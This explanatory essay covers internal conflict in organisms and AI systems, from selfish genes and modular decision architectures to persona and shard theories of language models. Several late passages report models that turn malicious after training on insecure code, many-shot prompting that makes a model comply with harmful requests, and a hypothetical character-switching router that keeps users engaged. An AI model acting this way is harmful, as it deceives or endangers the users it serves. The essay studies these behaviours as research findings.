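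The theory makes the testable prediction that people will feel more torn over decisions that affect relatives on only one side of the family, such as half-siblings or a mother's nieces, than over equally important decisions that affect full siblings. A dieter's choice about cake has no obvious effect on her relatives, so the theory is unlikely to explain her struggle.

### The parliament of genes

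Imprinted genes are one of several sources of genetic conflict. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) defines such elements as stretches of DNA that increase their own transmission at the expense of other genes in the genome, even if this doesn't help the organism or harms it. One kind, carried on the X chromosome of some flies, kills sperm that carry a Y, so more of the male's offspring are daughters, who inherit his X. Fewer copies of the genes on his other chromosomes are passed on, because he has less sperm and because sons would have more offspring on average than daughters in a population short of males.

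The biologist Egbert Leigh argued in 1971 that when a selfish genetic element harms the organism, the other genes will usually suppress it. The harm reduces the transmission of almost all of them, so selection favours any mutation among them that suppresses the element. Leigh called the genome a parliament of genes, in which a small "cabal" faces a much larger majority. *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) uses a mathematical model to examine when the majority can suppress selfish elements.

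Their model concerns a gene that spreads by distorting some trait of the organism. If only one of an animal's two copies is the distorter, it enters a share (1 + t)/2 of the offspring instead of the usual half. The distortion reduces the animal's number of offspring by a fraction c. The distorter spreads when

c < t(1 − c)

Suppose t is 0.5 and c is 0.25. A carrier has 25 per cent fewer offspring than normal but passes the distorter to 75 per cent of them. The distorter therefore leaves 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, copies for every 0.5 that an ordinary gene leaves, so it spreads until every animal has it. Each animal then has 25 per cent fewer offspring than before.

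Now suppose a mutation elsewhere in the genome silences the distorter but reduces the number of offspring by 1 per cent. Animals with this suppressor have 99 offspring for every 75 that the others have, so the suppressor spreads. The distorter loses its advantage in transmission and eventually disappears. In general, a suppressor spreads when it reduces the number of offspring by a proportion smaller than c. The reduction is probably small, since one known suppressor in fruit flies works by destroying the messenger RNA that a distorting gene produces.

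A distorter can survive if it reduces the animal's fitness by only half of 1 per cent, because suppressing it would reduce fitness more. But mutants that distort more will often replace it, because they transmit themselves better. These mutants also do the animal more harm, which makes suppressing them worthwhile. Selection for stronger distortion therefore tends to lead to the distorters' elimination.

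Suppressors also take time to appear. If distorters and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, and distorters appear one at a time, the average distortion over the long run is approximately

kθ/(1 − θ)

where k is the strength of each distorter and θ is the cabal's share of the genome. The genes in a human female that would gain from a surplus of daughters make up about 4 per cent of the genome, so the average would be about 4 per cent of full strength. A cabal of half the genome would produce distortion at full strength.

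Evidence from flies supports the model. Wild populations of *Drosophila simulans* with stronger distortion of the sex ratio also have stronger suppression. Crossing related species sometimes separates a hidden distorter from its suppressor, which skews the sex ratio of the offspring. In another case, a suppressor spread through a whole population in about five generations.

### Where suppression fails

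Scott and West expect distortion to persist when it is weak, when suppressing it greatly reduces fitness, or when a large share of the genome gains from it. Maternal and paternal genes seem to be the worst case, since each set is about half of the genome. But most genes are not imprinted and have the same effect whichever parent they came from. Selection on these genes depends on the average of the maternal and paternal interests, so they can act as a majority between the two extremes. Scott and West also modelled an imprinted gene for helping relatives, and again found that its effect was either small or suppressed. In mice, though, *Igf2* and the gene for its receptor have both persisted, and a pup's size depends on the balance between them.

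The model also leaves out selfish elements that do not spread by changing a trait. One example, known since the 1950s, is *Segregation Distorter*, a group of linked genes in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* that kills sperm carrying a rival version of the chromosome. This reduces the male's fertility, a side effect that makes *Segregation Distorter* spread less well. It persists at low frequency in the wild. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, surveyed 90 strains of flies and found widespread suppressors, which appear to have contained *Segregation Distorter* without eliminating it. Some other elements of this kind may have persisted at stable frequencies for hundreds of thousands of years, according to *Ancient gene drives*.

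A suppressor doesn't always spread by helping the whole genome. In fission yeast, the gene *wtf13* makes a poison that kills spores that lack the antidote. *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry* describes a second gene, *wtf18-2*, that protects only the spores that inherit it. This limits the damage, but *wtf18-2* also benefits when the poison kills competing spores.

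### When an organism has one goal

Organisms seem to act as coherent wholes, although selfish genes and cancer cells can undermine them from within. In *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict*, Patten, Schenkel and Ågren (2023) call this the "paradox of the organism". The parliament of genes resolves much of the paradox. Scott and West conclude that biologists can often still treat an individual as if it were trying to maximize its fitness, even if selfish elements are common.

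According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Okasha's 2018 book holds that treating something as an agent is useful only if it has unity of purpose, much as explaining a person's behavior by her beliefs and desires requires some psychological unity. Organisms usually meet this condition better than genes or groups do.

An organism can meet this condition for some traits and not for others. All the genes that build a heart gain if it beats reliably for seventy years. But in the earlier example, a foetus's maternal genes gained from taking more food from its mother only up to a cost of 20, its unmarked genes up to 40, and its paternal genes at almost any cost. We can treat the foetus as one agent with the goal of staying alive, but no single amount of food would best serve all of its genes.

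Selection can unify the genome without any agreement among genes. John and David needed a contract that both would sign and neither could escape, whereas a suppressor gene can silence a distorter gene even if the distorter gains nothing. Even with a fully unified genome, motives such as hunger and fear could still conflict.

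## Simulated agents with one objective or several

Several mathematical models and simulations compare agents that have a single objective with agents divided into parts that have their own. In most of them, the divided design does better under some conditions. We might expect selection to favour a single objective if it acts only on the whole animal, because the circuits behind hunger and fear survive or die together, unlike genes with different routes into the next generation. The strength of the evidence for divided designs depends on what the modellers assumed about the undivided one.

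### Conflict in a system with one purpose

In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analysed decision-making systems mathematically. They found that, under natural physiological limits, the best possible system can contain "selfish" agents that conflict with one another, even though the whole system has a single purpose. Conflict can therefore arise inside a group even when selection acts only on the group.

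Similarly, a firm's owner who cares only about profit may still pay her salespeople for each order and her credit officers for each bad debt they avoid, because nobody in either office can work out how an order will affect profit. The two offices then quarrel over which customers to accept. The salespeople would earn more if the credit office closed, even though the owner would lose money.

Something similar could happen in a brain whose circuits are each too small to do the whole calculation. Suppose an animal should approach a berry bush whenever the food is worth more than the danger, both rated from 0 to 10. One circuit can estimate the food and another the danger, but neither can estimate both. If the first pushes the animal toward the bush and the second pushes it away, each in proportion to its estimate, a food value of 9 outweighs a danger of 7, and the animal correctly approaches.

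A sceptic could describe the same two circuits as serving one goal, the good of the animal. If food and danger both average 5, the food circuit's 9 is equivalent to an estimate that approaching is worth 9 − 5, or 4, to the animal. The danger circuit's 7 is equivalent to an estimate of 5 − 7, or −2. These estimates add up to 2, the same answer as before.

Circuits that push an animal in opposite directions are weak evidence of conflict between them. Better evidence would be a circuit that suppresses another even when this leaves the animal worse off. Burnett's experiments on mice don't provide this evidence, because the mice's hunger neurons often suppressed other drives only when food was accessible.

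Livnat and Pippenger's claim is about what is possible, so one well-designed unified brain would not refute it. But the claim would tell us little about real animals if a unified circuit usually did as well as a divided one of the same size.

### A taste for intermediate goals

Limited knowledge also affects which evolved desires are useful to an animal. In Landsburg's thought experiment, God gave people an appetite for food, but he could have given them a single desire for descendants and left them to discover that eating helps. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels argued in 2006 that the single desire would be best only if people already understood how their actions lead to descendants. Because they don't, selection does better by attaching utility to intermediate goals such as food.

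Some of these links are almost impossible to learn in one lifetime. Suppose families have four surviving children on average, give or take two, and eating a certain fruit raises the average by 1 per cent. Someone would have to compare tens of thousands of families to detect the difference reliably. Selection acts on the difference over many generations and produces a taste for the fruit. A taste is also more flexible than a fixed rule about what to eat, because the person can still judge which fruit is ripe and whether the tree is worth climbing.

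This would explain why people have several motives, but it doesn't imply several choosers, since one chooser could weigh food, safety and sex on a single scale. The argument would be much weaker if people's strongest desires were for things whose benefits our ancestors could easily have learned.

### Two advisers and an arbiter

Mutations may be another reason for division. *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures* (Bisin and Iantchev, 2010) compares two designs, each with three modules. In the modular design, two modules recommend actions and are not directly connected to each other. The third module, an arbiter, carries out whichever recommendation is closer to its own preferred action. In the unitary design, all three modules are connected and together produce one action.

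Suppose the best response to a predator is to hide. Both advisers recommend hiding until a mutation makes one of them recommend running. The arbiter still favours hiding, so it follows the undamaged adviser. A mutation in the arbiter alone also does no harm, because hiding is the only option the advisers give it. In the unitary design, a mutation in any module changes the action for the worse.

In the smallest version of the model, a third harmful mutation is fatal. A modular animal acts exactly as it should with one mutation, and also with two if both are in the same module, which happens one time in three. A unitary animal does worse after each of its first two mutations.

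Bisin and Iantchev prove that, in a stable environment, a population with the modular design eventually grows faster than one with the unitary design, whatever their starting numbers. This holds even if the two designs use the same amount of energy. Disagreement between modules also becomes common. In a numerical example, 63 per cent of the modular population had modules that favoured different actions, although almost every animal took the best action.

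"Conflict" here means that two modules recommend different actions. Unlike a dieter's struggle, this disagreement does not affect what the animal does, so selection does not remove it.

The proof also relies heavily on Bisin and Iantchev's assumption that every mutation harms the unitary design. It compares how many survivors and offspring each type of animal contributes to the next period. These figures differ because of the assumption, and every figure for the modular design is at least as high as the matching figure for the unitary one. Faster growth for the modular design then follows from a standard theorem. But a densely connected system can have spare capacity too. Engineers can often delete many of the connections in a trained neural network without much loss of performance. If connected brains tolerate mutations in a similar way, the modular design loses much of its advantage.

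To make the model easier to solve, Bisin and Iantchev also assume that mutations are rare enough that an animal never gets two in the same period, and that animals mate only with their own type. The first assumption is reasonable, but the second is harder to believe, because animals can't see how other animals make decisions. For random mating, they offer a weaker result. It holds only near a steady state, and only if the modular animals' expected number of offspring, multiplied by the share of their males that have no mutations, still exceeds the unitary animals' expected number.

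This condition is demanding. In the example where 63 per cent of animals had disagreeing modules, at most 37 per cent could be free of mutations. If the same were true of the males, the modular animals would need enough of an energy advantage to have about 2.7 times as many offspring. They might succeed with a smaller advantage, but the proof wouldn't guarantee it.

### When the best action keeps changing

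The unitary design has its own advantage in a changing environment. Bisin and Iantchev assume that its extra connections let it detect and adjust to smaller changes but use more energy. They cite an estimate that signalling between neurons accounts for more than three quarters of the brain's energy use, so the extra energy needed could be substantial.

Suppose the environment alternates between two states that only the unitary design can tell apart. The modular animals keep taking the action that suited the first state. If their design is precise enough, it misses only small changes, and its lower energy use and resistance to mutations outweigh the mistakes. Below a certain level of precision, the mistakes can outweigh these benefits, and if the design is imprecise enough, the unitary population grows faster. Bisin and Iantchev prove that there is a level of precision above which the modular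 population grows faster, but they cannot tell whether real brains reach it.

They also argue that disagreement between modules becomes useful in such an environment because it makes animals behave differently from one another. Variety can help a population. Suppose birds that nest in a valley leave 3 offspring each in a dry year and 0.2 in a wet one, while birds that nest on a ridge do the reverse. If dry and wet years alternate and every bird nests in the valley, the population shrinks to 0.6 times its size every two years (3 × 0.2) and eventually dies out. If half of each generation nests in each place, the population grows to 1.6 times its size every year.

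Internal conflict can't provide this benefit in Samuelson and Swinkels's model, because people in the same situation all make the same choice. It can in Bisin and Iantchev's model, because a population with different mutations in different modules already includes some animals suited to the other state and others that need only a few more mutations to adapt.

In their numerical example, the environment switches every generation. The share of animals with disagreeing modules rises from 63 to 78 per cent, and between 45 and 90 per cent of animals in each generation take an action that isn't the best one at the time. But the example doesn't show that the variety is an advantage. An animal leaves 1.03 offspring on average if its action is the best one, 1.01 if it is one step away and 0.99 if it is two steps away. Over two generations, a line of animals that always takes the best action for the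 first state multiplies by 1.03 × 0.99, or about 1.02. A line that always takes the action halfway between the two multiplies by 1.01 × 1.01, which is also about 1.02. The figures are identical before rounding, so selection over a full cycle favours neither action. Different kinds of animal survive side by side mainly because none does worse in the long run.

Field or laboratory evidence could strengthen the argument. If it is right, animals from changeable environments should vary more in how they respond to the same situation than their relatives from stable environments, and those differences should come from circuits that favour different actions. If the responses varied more but did not come from such circuits, that would suggest that some other mechanism spreads the risk.

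Bisin and Iantchev see their results as an evolutionary justification for economists' models of several selves. Their arbiter can approximate Shefrin and Thaler's planner when the advisers recommend consumption under different degrees of self-control. It follows the recommendation closest to what the planner would prefer. The two kinds of model are therefore compatible, but random mutations don't explain why a module would care only about immediate consumption.

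### Feasting and storing

*The evolution and devolution of cognitive control* (Tomlin, Rand and colleagues, 2015) simulates a population of agents that search and compete for food. Each agent has two ways of acting, which differ in speed and foresight. An agent acting automatically eats everything it finds, while one acting in a controlled way works out how much to eat now and how much to store, based on its present energy, its reserves and how often it has been finding food.

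Storing food helps because each extra mouthful adds less energy than the one before. For example, if the benefit of a meal is the square root of its size, eating 4 units at once is worth 2, while eating 1 unit on each of four days is worth 4. But deliberation is slow, so if a controlled agent and an automatic one reach the same food at the same time, the automatic one gets it all.

Each agent has a fixed probability of acting in a controlled way, which it inherits from its parent with occasional small changes. The simulations began with agents that always acted automatically. When Tomlin and colleagues kept the population and food supply constant, control did best where food was scarce and competitors were few. Plentiful food made saving less useful, and crowding led to more contests that controlled agents would lose. In some richer environments, the population evolved until agents acted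 sometimes in a controlled way and sometimes automatically.

Control also changes the conditions that favour it. In one set of simulations, the population grew when its average energy was above a threshold and shrank when it was below. The results depended on how high the threshold was:

| Energy needed for growth | Small starting population | Large starting population |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Control spreads, then declines as crowding increases | Control never becomes common |
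| Medium | Control peaks, then falls to a moderate level | Control settles at a moderate level |
| High | The population dies out before control can spread | Control takes over and the population recovers |

In another set of simulations, the population stayed at 10,000, but agents with surplus energy and a high level of control made the environment richer, as an invention might. At intermediate starting levels of food, control spread and food became more plentiful. Automatic agents then did well on the extra food that controlled agents had produced, control declined, and the environment became poor again. Control could then spread again, and the cycle repeated.

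The results were similar as long as automatic agents won more than half of the contests. They also held up when automatic agents could draw on stored food and evolve a better fixed rule for eating. But each agent chooses between its two ways of acting at random, regardless of the situation. An agent that acted automatically when a rival was nearby and deliberated when it was alone could get most of the benefit of both. If such agents could evolve with few drawbacks, control might no longer rise and fall.

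The lottery also makes each agent inconsistent. With the same hunger and reserves, an agent sometimes eats everything and sometimes saves a share. Selection can still keep this mixture for as long as conditions favour it, without steadily pushing the agents towards a single way of choosing. The explanation would be less convincing for people if deliberating lost them few contests.

### Four learners in one body

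In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and improves its estimates of how much reward each action will lead to. A standard program maximizes a single reward total. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares a standard program with one divided into parts for its different needs.

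Each agent moved around a grid with a different resource concentrated near each corner, and could see only a three-by-three patch of squares. It had four internal levels, comparable to a body's levels of water or sugar, which each started at 0.5 and had a target of 5. At each step, every level fell by 0.004 and rose by the amount of the matching resource on the agent's new square. The agent had 30,000 steps to learn, with no resets.

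In one design, a single neural network received a reward for reducing the combined shortfall. In the other, four smaller networks each received a reward for bringing one level closer to its target. Each smaller network estimated the value of every move, and the agent usually made the move with the highest total across the four. Both designs had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, and Dulberg and colleagues gave both the discount factor that suited the single network best.

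The divided agents needed less help to explore. Learning programs usually begin with a period of mostly random moves, because otherwise they may settle on the first tolerable habit they find. The researchers tried periods of up to 10,000 steps, and the single network did better with longer ones. The divided agents did at least as well as the best single networks even when they had almost no such period and only 1 per cent of their moves were random. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need also serves as exploration for the others. When the network for water has the most influence, the agent goes to the water, and the network for food learns about squares it would not have chosen.

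The divided agents also brought their levels to the target sooner than the single network, which overshot first. Division can make learning easier by giving each part a smaller problem. *Separation of Concerns in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017), which takes the idea of specialized agents from Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, gives the example of a robot collecting fruit on a grid of 100 squares. With five fruits, there are 100⁶, or a trillion, combinations of positions for the robot and the fruits. If a separate learner handles each fruit and ignores the rest, each learner has only 10,000 combinations to consider, and all five can learn at once.

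That explanation doesn't apply directly to Dulberg's agents, because each of the four networks received all the information the single network did. They may have learned to ignore what was irrelevant to their own rewards, but their inputs still included it.

The biggest difference came halfway through training, at step 15,000, when the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, a higher value than any of the networks had encountered. The divided agents kept the other three levels close to their targets, while the single network's levels drifted away and did not clearly recover.

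Part of this failure may come from the formula that combined the needs. The single network's reward was the fall in

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

where each d is the distance of one level from its target. A separate network's reward was the fall in its own d². Suppose one level improves from 2 units away to 1, and the others are on target. Both designs then give a reward of 4 − 1, or 3. Now fix another level at 20, which is 15 above its target. The separate network still gets 3 for the same improvement, but the single network gets √(15⁴ + 2⁴) − √(15⁴ + 1⁴), or about 0.03. The fixed level has made the reward for looking after the others about ninety times smaller.

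A fairer test would reward the single network for reducing the plain sum of the four squares, because then one fixed level would not affect the reward for the other three. If that network also failed, that would be better evidence that division itself makes an agent robust. The preprint doesn't report this comparison.

The journal article that followed, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), tested the two designs in more varied environments. Divided agents again explored without outside help and coped better when the environment changed, and they still did well as the number of needs increased. The article attributes these advantages to exploration and to more efficient internal representations. These results make it less likely that the whole advantage comes from one unusual test. Researchers could challenge them by giving a single network an equally convenient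 reward and a good exploration method, then checking whether it performs as well.

### The agent that never moves

Adding up the values that separate parts have learned can also lead to absurd choices. Suppose an agent stands between food on its left and water on its right, each worth 10. Taking one makes the other disappear. The agent can go left, go right or wait, and a reward loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay.

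Each part estimates an action's value assuming that its own preferred action will follow. The food part's estimate for waiting assumes the agent will go left at the next step, so it is 0.9 × 10, or 9. The water part's estimate is also 9, because it assumes the agent will go right.

| Action | Food part | Water part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Go right | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 9 | 9 | 18 |

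Waiting has the highest total, so the agent waits. The totals are the same at the next step, so it waits again and never eats or drinks. This resembles Buridan's ass, but here the error is in adding the two estimates, which describe futures that can't both happen.

The totals for waiting and moving are equal when the discount factor is 0.5, as in Dulberg's preprint, because each part then values waiting at 5. But a low discount factor doesn't reliably prevent waiting. With four rewards in four directions, waiting would be worth 4 × 5, or 20, while any move would be worth 10.

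Dulberg's agents avoided this problem for other reasons. They had no option to wait, and visiting one resource didn't use up the others. In the example with a discount factor of 0.9, suppose the water remains while the agent eats. The agent can then walk back and drink two steps later, so going left is worth 0.81 × 10, or 8.1, to the water part. The total for going left is then 18.1, against 18 for waiting, so the agent moves.

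Choosing the action with the single highest value would also avoid the trap, because going left is worth 10 to the food part and waiting is worth at most 9 to either part. Van Seijen and colleagues mention this rule among several for combining the learners' estimates. Under it, the fruit-collecting robot always goes to the nearest fruit, which is sensible but doesn't always produce the shortest route overall. They openly accept such imperfections because they aim for reasonable rather than optimal behaviour on hard problems.

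In 2003, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars proposed a more thorough remedy, in which each part learns what it will actually receive given how the whole agent behaves. If the agent always waits, the food and water parts both learn that waiting brings them nothing and value it at 0, so going left or right immediately has a higher total. If the agent instead tends to wait once and then go left or right with equal chances, each part values waiting at 0.9 × 5, or 4.5. The total is 9, still less than the total for moving immediately.

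Basing each part's estimates on the agent's actual behaviour makes the parts less independent. The food part has to revise its estimates whenever the water part learns something that changes what the agent does. This problem doesn't arise if each part calculates its estimates as though it alone will choose the agent's later actions. In van Seijen's framework, such parts can learn stably side by side, provided that each has all the information relevant to its own reward. However, their estimates may settle quickly and still be wrong about what the agent will do.

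Russell and Zimdars showed that with their method an agent learns to maximize the sum of its parts' rewards. This works because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, the property behind Harsanyi's weighted sum. An agent with four separate learners would then make the same choices as an ideal single learner given the summed reward. Dividing the agent could still help it learn those choices faster or cope better when the environment changed.

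## AI systems made of several parts

Dulberg's agents had four parts because researchers built four networks and gave each its own reward. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, is usually a single neural network. Developers train it first to predict text and then to be a helpful assistant. If it contains anything like competing motives, they formed during training without anyone designing them. A company can also create a different kind of multi-part system by running many instances of a model at once, each with its own task and record of events, and letting them exchange messages.

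### Shards

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed in 2022 that human values consist of many learned influences on decisions, which they call shards. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person whose reward system responds when a friend smiles. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a friendship shard, which becomes active in similar situations and makes visits and jokes more likely.

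Like Ainslie's interests, shards form through reward and can conflict. But an interest gains strength as its reward gets closer, while a shard gains strength when the situation resembles those that formed it. Turner and Pope compare the contest to bidding. When a child thinks of juice, the juice shard favours the kinds of plans that led to juice before, other shards favour other plans, and the child's final plan has to combine them somehow.

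Pope and Turner also apply the theory to AI. AXRP (2023), a podcast that interviewed Pope, describes the theory as emphasizing what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research, says the theory aims to explain a learner's values by the pattern of rewards the learner received. The theory predicts that a network rewarded for one thing will learn several goals that tended to go along with the reward, each active in different circumstances.

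Ulisse Mini, Turner and colleagues examined a case like this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). Other researchers had trained a network to reach cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels inside the network that tracked the cheese, and could partly control where the network went by altering them.

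The evidence for a separate part is better here than for most such claims about human minds, because the researchers located the part and changed it directly. It doesn't show that the network as a whole was inconsistent, because a single utility function that gave weight to both the cheese and the corner might produce the same routes. "Shard" also has no precise definition, which makes it easy to posit too many shards.

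### A cast of characters

A network that predicts stories has to model the people in them. *The persona selection model*, a 2026 essay by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a woman who asks an ex-colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, the network has to represent what each of them wants. The essay calls such characters personas and argues that later training mainly selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, which then answers users.

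Training selects among characters roughly as evidence updates a belief. Suppose the network starts with a 90 per cent probability that the Assistant is conscientious and a 10 per cent probability that it is malicious. In training, the Assistant inserts an unrequested security flaw into a user's program. If a conscientious character would do this 1 per cent of the time and a malicious one 50 per cent, the probability of malice rises to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.009), or about 85 per cent. If the user had asked for a flawed program, both characters would probably have supplied one, and the probability of malice would stay near 10 per cent.

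In experiments, language models trained to write insecure code later expressed a wish to harm people, but not when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, answered unrelated questions as though it were the nineteenth century, and said that the United States had 38 states.

Shard theory and the persona selection model are compatible, but they emphasize different predictions. If training only strengthened separate tendencies, we might expect archaic bird names to bring other archaic names with them. A change in the number of states is easier to explain if traits come in bundles that belong to a character. (A shard theorist could reply that the network had learned a general tendency to imitate old books.)

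According to the essay, training leaves a range of possible Assistants rather than one consistent character, and the conversation so far affects which one appears. For instance, if a prompt contains many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, the model may comply with one it would normally refuse. Anthropic's *assistant axis* describes a direction in a model's neural activity that indicates when the model is drifting towards another character. Researchers can keep the model closer to the Assistant by limiting activity along that direction.

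The essay also discusses whether anything besides the characters has goals. On one view, the network is like a computer's operating system, which runs the characters and has no goals of its own. On another, it is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. The researchers also describe an intermediate possibility, in which a router chooses among the characters. If developers rewarded a chatbot for keeping users engaged, the network might learn to estimate when a user is getting bored and switch to a different character. No character would have the goal of keeping people talking, but the whole system would behave as though it did. A list of every character's goals would omit this one, because it would belong to the rule that chooses among them.

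### Preferences that grow more consistent

A model with many possible characters might have chaotic preferences, but the best-known measurements suggest otherwise. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to say which of the two they preferred. The researchers asked repeatedly, swapped the order of the options, and combined the answers. They then looked for an average utility μ and a variance σ² for each outcome that would fit this formula:

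P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If x's average utility is 1 unit higher than y's and their variances add up to 1, a model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. The largest models' preferences formed cycles in less than 1 per cent of groups of three outcomes, compared with the 25 per cent expected if they had chosen at random within each pair. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their outcomes, as an expected-utility maximizer would. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

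These results are good evidence against the idea that language models' stated preferences are just noise. They don't show that a model has only one part, because a coalition that adds up its members' utilities with fixed weights also has consistent preferences. The forced choice also makes completeness hard to test, since someone torn between teaching and nursing would still tick a box if she had to. A better test would be to take two options between which a model wavers, slightly improve one, like the raise in the teacher's pay, and see whether the model still wavers.

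The models may also be inconsistent over time. Mazeika and colleagues asked them to choose between $1,000 immediately and a different sum after 1 to 60 months. OpenAI's GPT-4o discounted the delayed money along a curve close to Ainslie's hyperbola, and the hyperbola fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the models care considerably about the long term. But an agent that applied the same curve anew each month would reverse its preferences like the drinker. The experiment didn't test for reversals, and the models could have learned the pattern from human writing.

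Critics object that such preferences shift with the wording of the question. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that changing the format of survey questions substantially altered the values that language models appeared to have. Mazeika and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging over the order of the options, but averaging can also hide it, because a model that always chose the first option would look the same as one with no preference. Their method finds preferences that are stable across the wordings they tried, and a user who asks once in different words may get a different answer.

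### When principles conflict

Developers publish principles that their models are supposed to follow, and these can conflict. For example, respecting a user's choices may require answering a question that a model would leave unanswered to prevent harm. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between values and gave them to twelve models from four companies. In over 70,000 cases, the models responded very differently from one another. These differences suggest that the written principles often fail to settle the choice, though they don't prove that any one model is internally divided.

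In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (2025), Andy Liu and colleagues studied how individual models rank conflicting values. Models gave more support to protective values such as harmlessness in multiple-choice questions, but shifted towards values such as user autonomy when they wrote free responses. This makes it hard to infer a single ranking from multiple-choice answers. Putting a detailed order of priorities in a model's instructions brought its behaviour 14 per cent closer to the intended ranking, so a designer can influence how the model resolves these conflicts, but only moderately.

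Conflicting lessons can also produce contradictions within a single answer. In the persona essay, an Anthropic model is asked whether 3 + 5 = 8 and answers first that this is incorrect, then that it is correct. The researchers guess that the network has learned both that the Assistant answers "no" to simple arithmetic questions and that the Assistant is knowledgeable. They compare this to an actor given inconsistent stage directions, an explanation that doesn't require more than one agent within the network.

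### The same question thirty times

Consistent preferences between outcomes don't guarantee consistent behaviour in a long task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave several models the same tasks at least 30 times each, and asked how far their errors were systematic. They divided error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from each other. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error. A model that always makes the same mistake scores 0, and one whose mistakes cancel out on average scores 1.

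Suppose a model writes a program ten times and the program passes a test eight times. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.8. The squared bias is 0.04, the variance is 0.16, and incoherence is 0.16/0.20, or 80 per cent. If the program passes only twice, incoherence is 20 per cent. On a single pass-or-fail test, the measure always equals the success rate, so the less reliable model counts as more coherent. The measure describes how a model fails, and a model with high incoherence can still do excellent work.

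The models were Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, and their tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Their errors became more incoherent as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, which could explain this, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. Success rates were similar, but the longer attempts were substantially more incoherent. This is fairly convincing evidence that the link between length and incoherence isn't due only to task difficulty, although it doesn't establish that length is the cause.

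On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster, so their remaining errors were more incoherent. All the language models date from 2025, and later systems may behave differently.

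The finding need not contradict the results on preferences, because the two studies measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues combined many short answers before looking for a ranking, which smooths out variation between answers. Hägele and colleagues measured that variation and found that averaging reduces it. When they averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. A model can therefore have fairly stable preferences on average and still behave erratically on any one attempt.

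High variance in a model's answers doesn't show that it contains rival parts. A single mechanism with some randomness would also give different answers, and in a long task an early mistake can change the rest of the attempt. To attribute the variation to competing parts, researchers would need to find different parts in control on different attempts, much as Richman's recordings predicted whether a mouse would choose food or water.

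### Several voices in one chain of reasoning

Some language models write out long reasoning before they answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that this text often resembles a conversation among people with different views. They collected reasoning from two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 8,262 problems, and used another language model to look for signs of dialogue. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely to ask and answer its own questions than a comparable model not trained to reason this way, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective. In the reasoning on one chemistry problem, the judging model identified five voices, including a sceptic who kept rechecking assumptions.

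To test whether the conversation helps, Kim and colleagues altered a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 while it worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. When they amplified a feature of its internal activity associated with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. Suppressing the feature lowered it to 23.8 per cent.

The feature clearly affects performance, but the benefit may not depend on having several voices. Amplifying the feature also made the model check its results much more often, and a person working alone does better by stopping to say "wait, that can't be right". Checking and similar habits statistically accounted for only a small part of the gain, so having several voices may still contribute, but this result doesn't confirm that it does.

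They also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same kind of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers and, to a small extent, the right format. After 250 rounds its accuracy had risen from near zero to about 58 per cent, and its reasoning contained more questions and more conflict between approaches. Partway through training, the judging model identified two characters in the reasoning, one methodical and one more exploratory. The two seldom reconciled their approaches, so they competed more than they negotiated.

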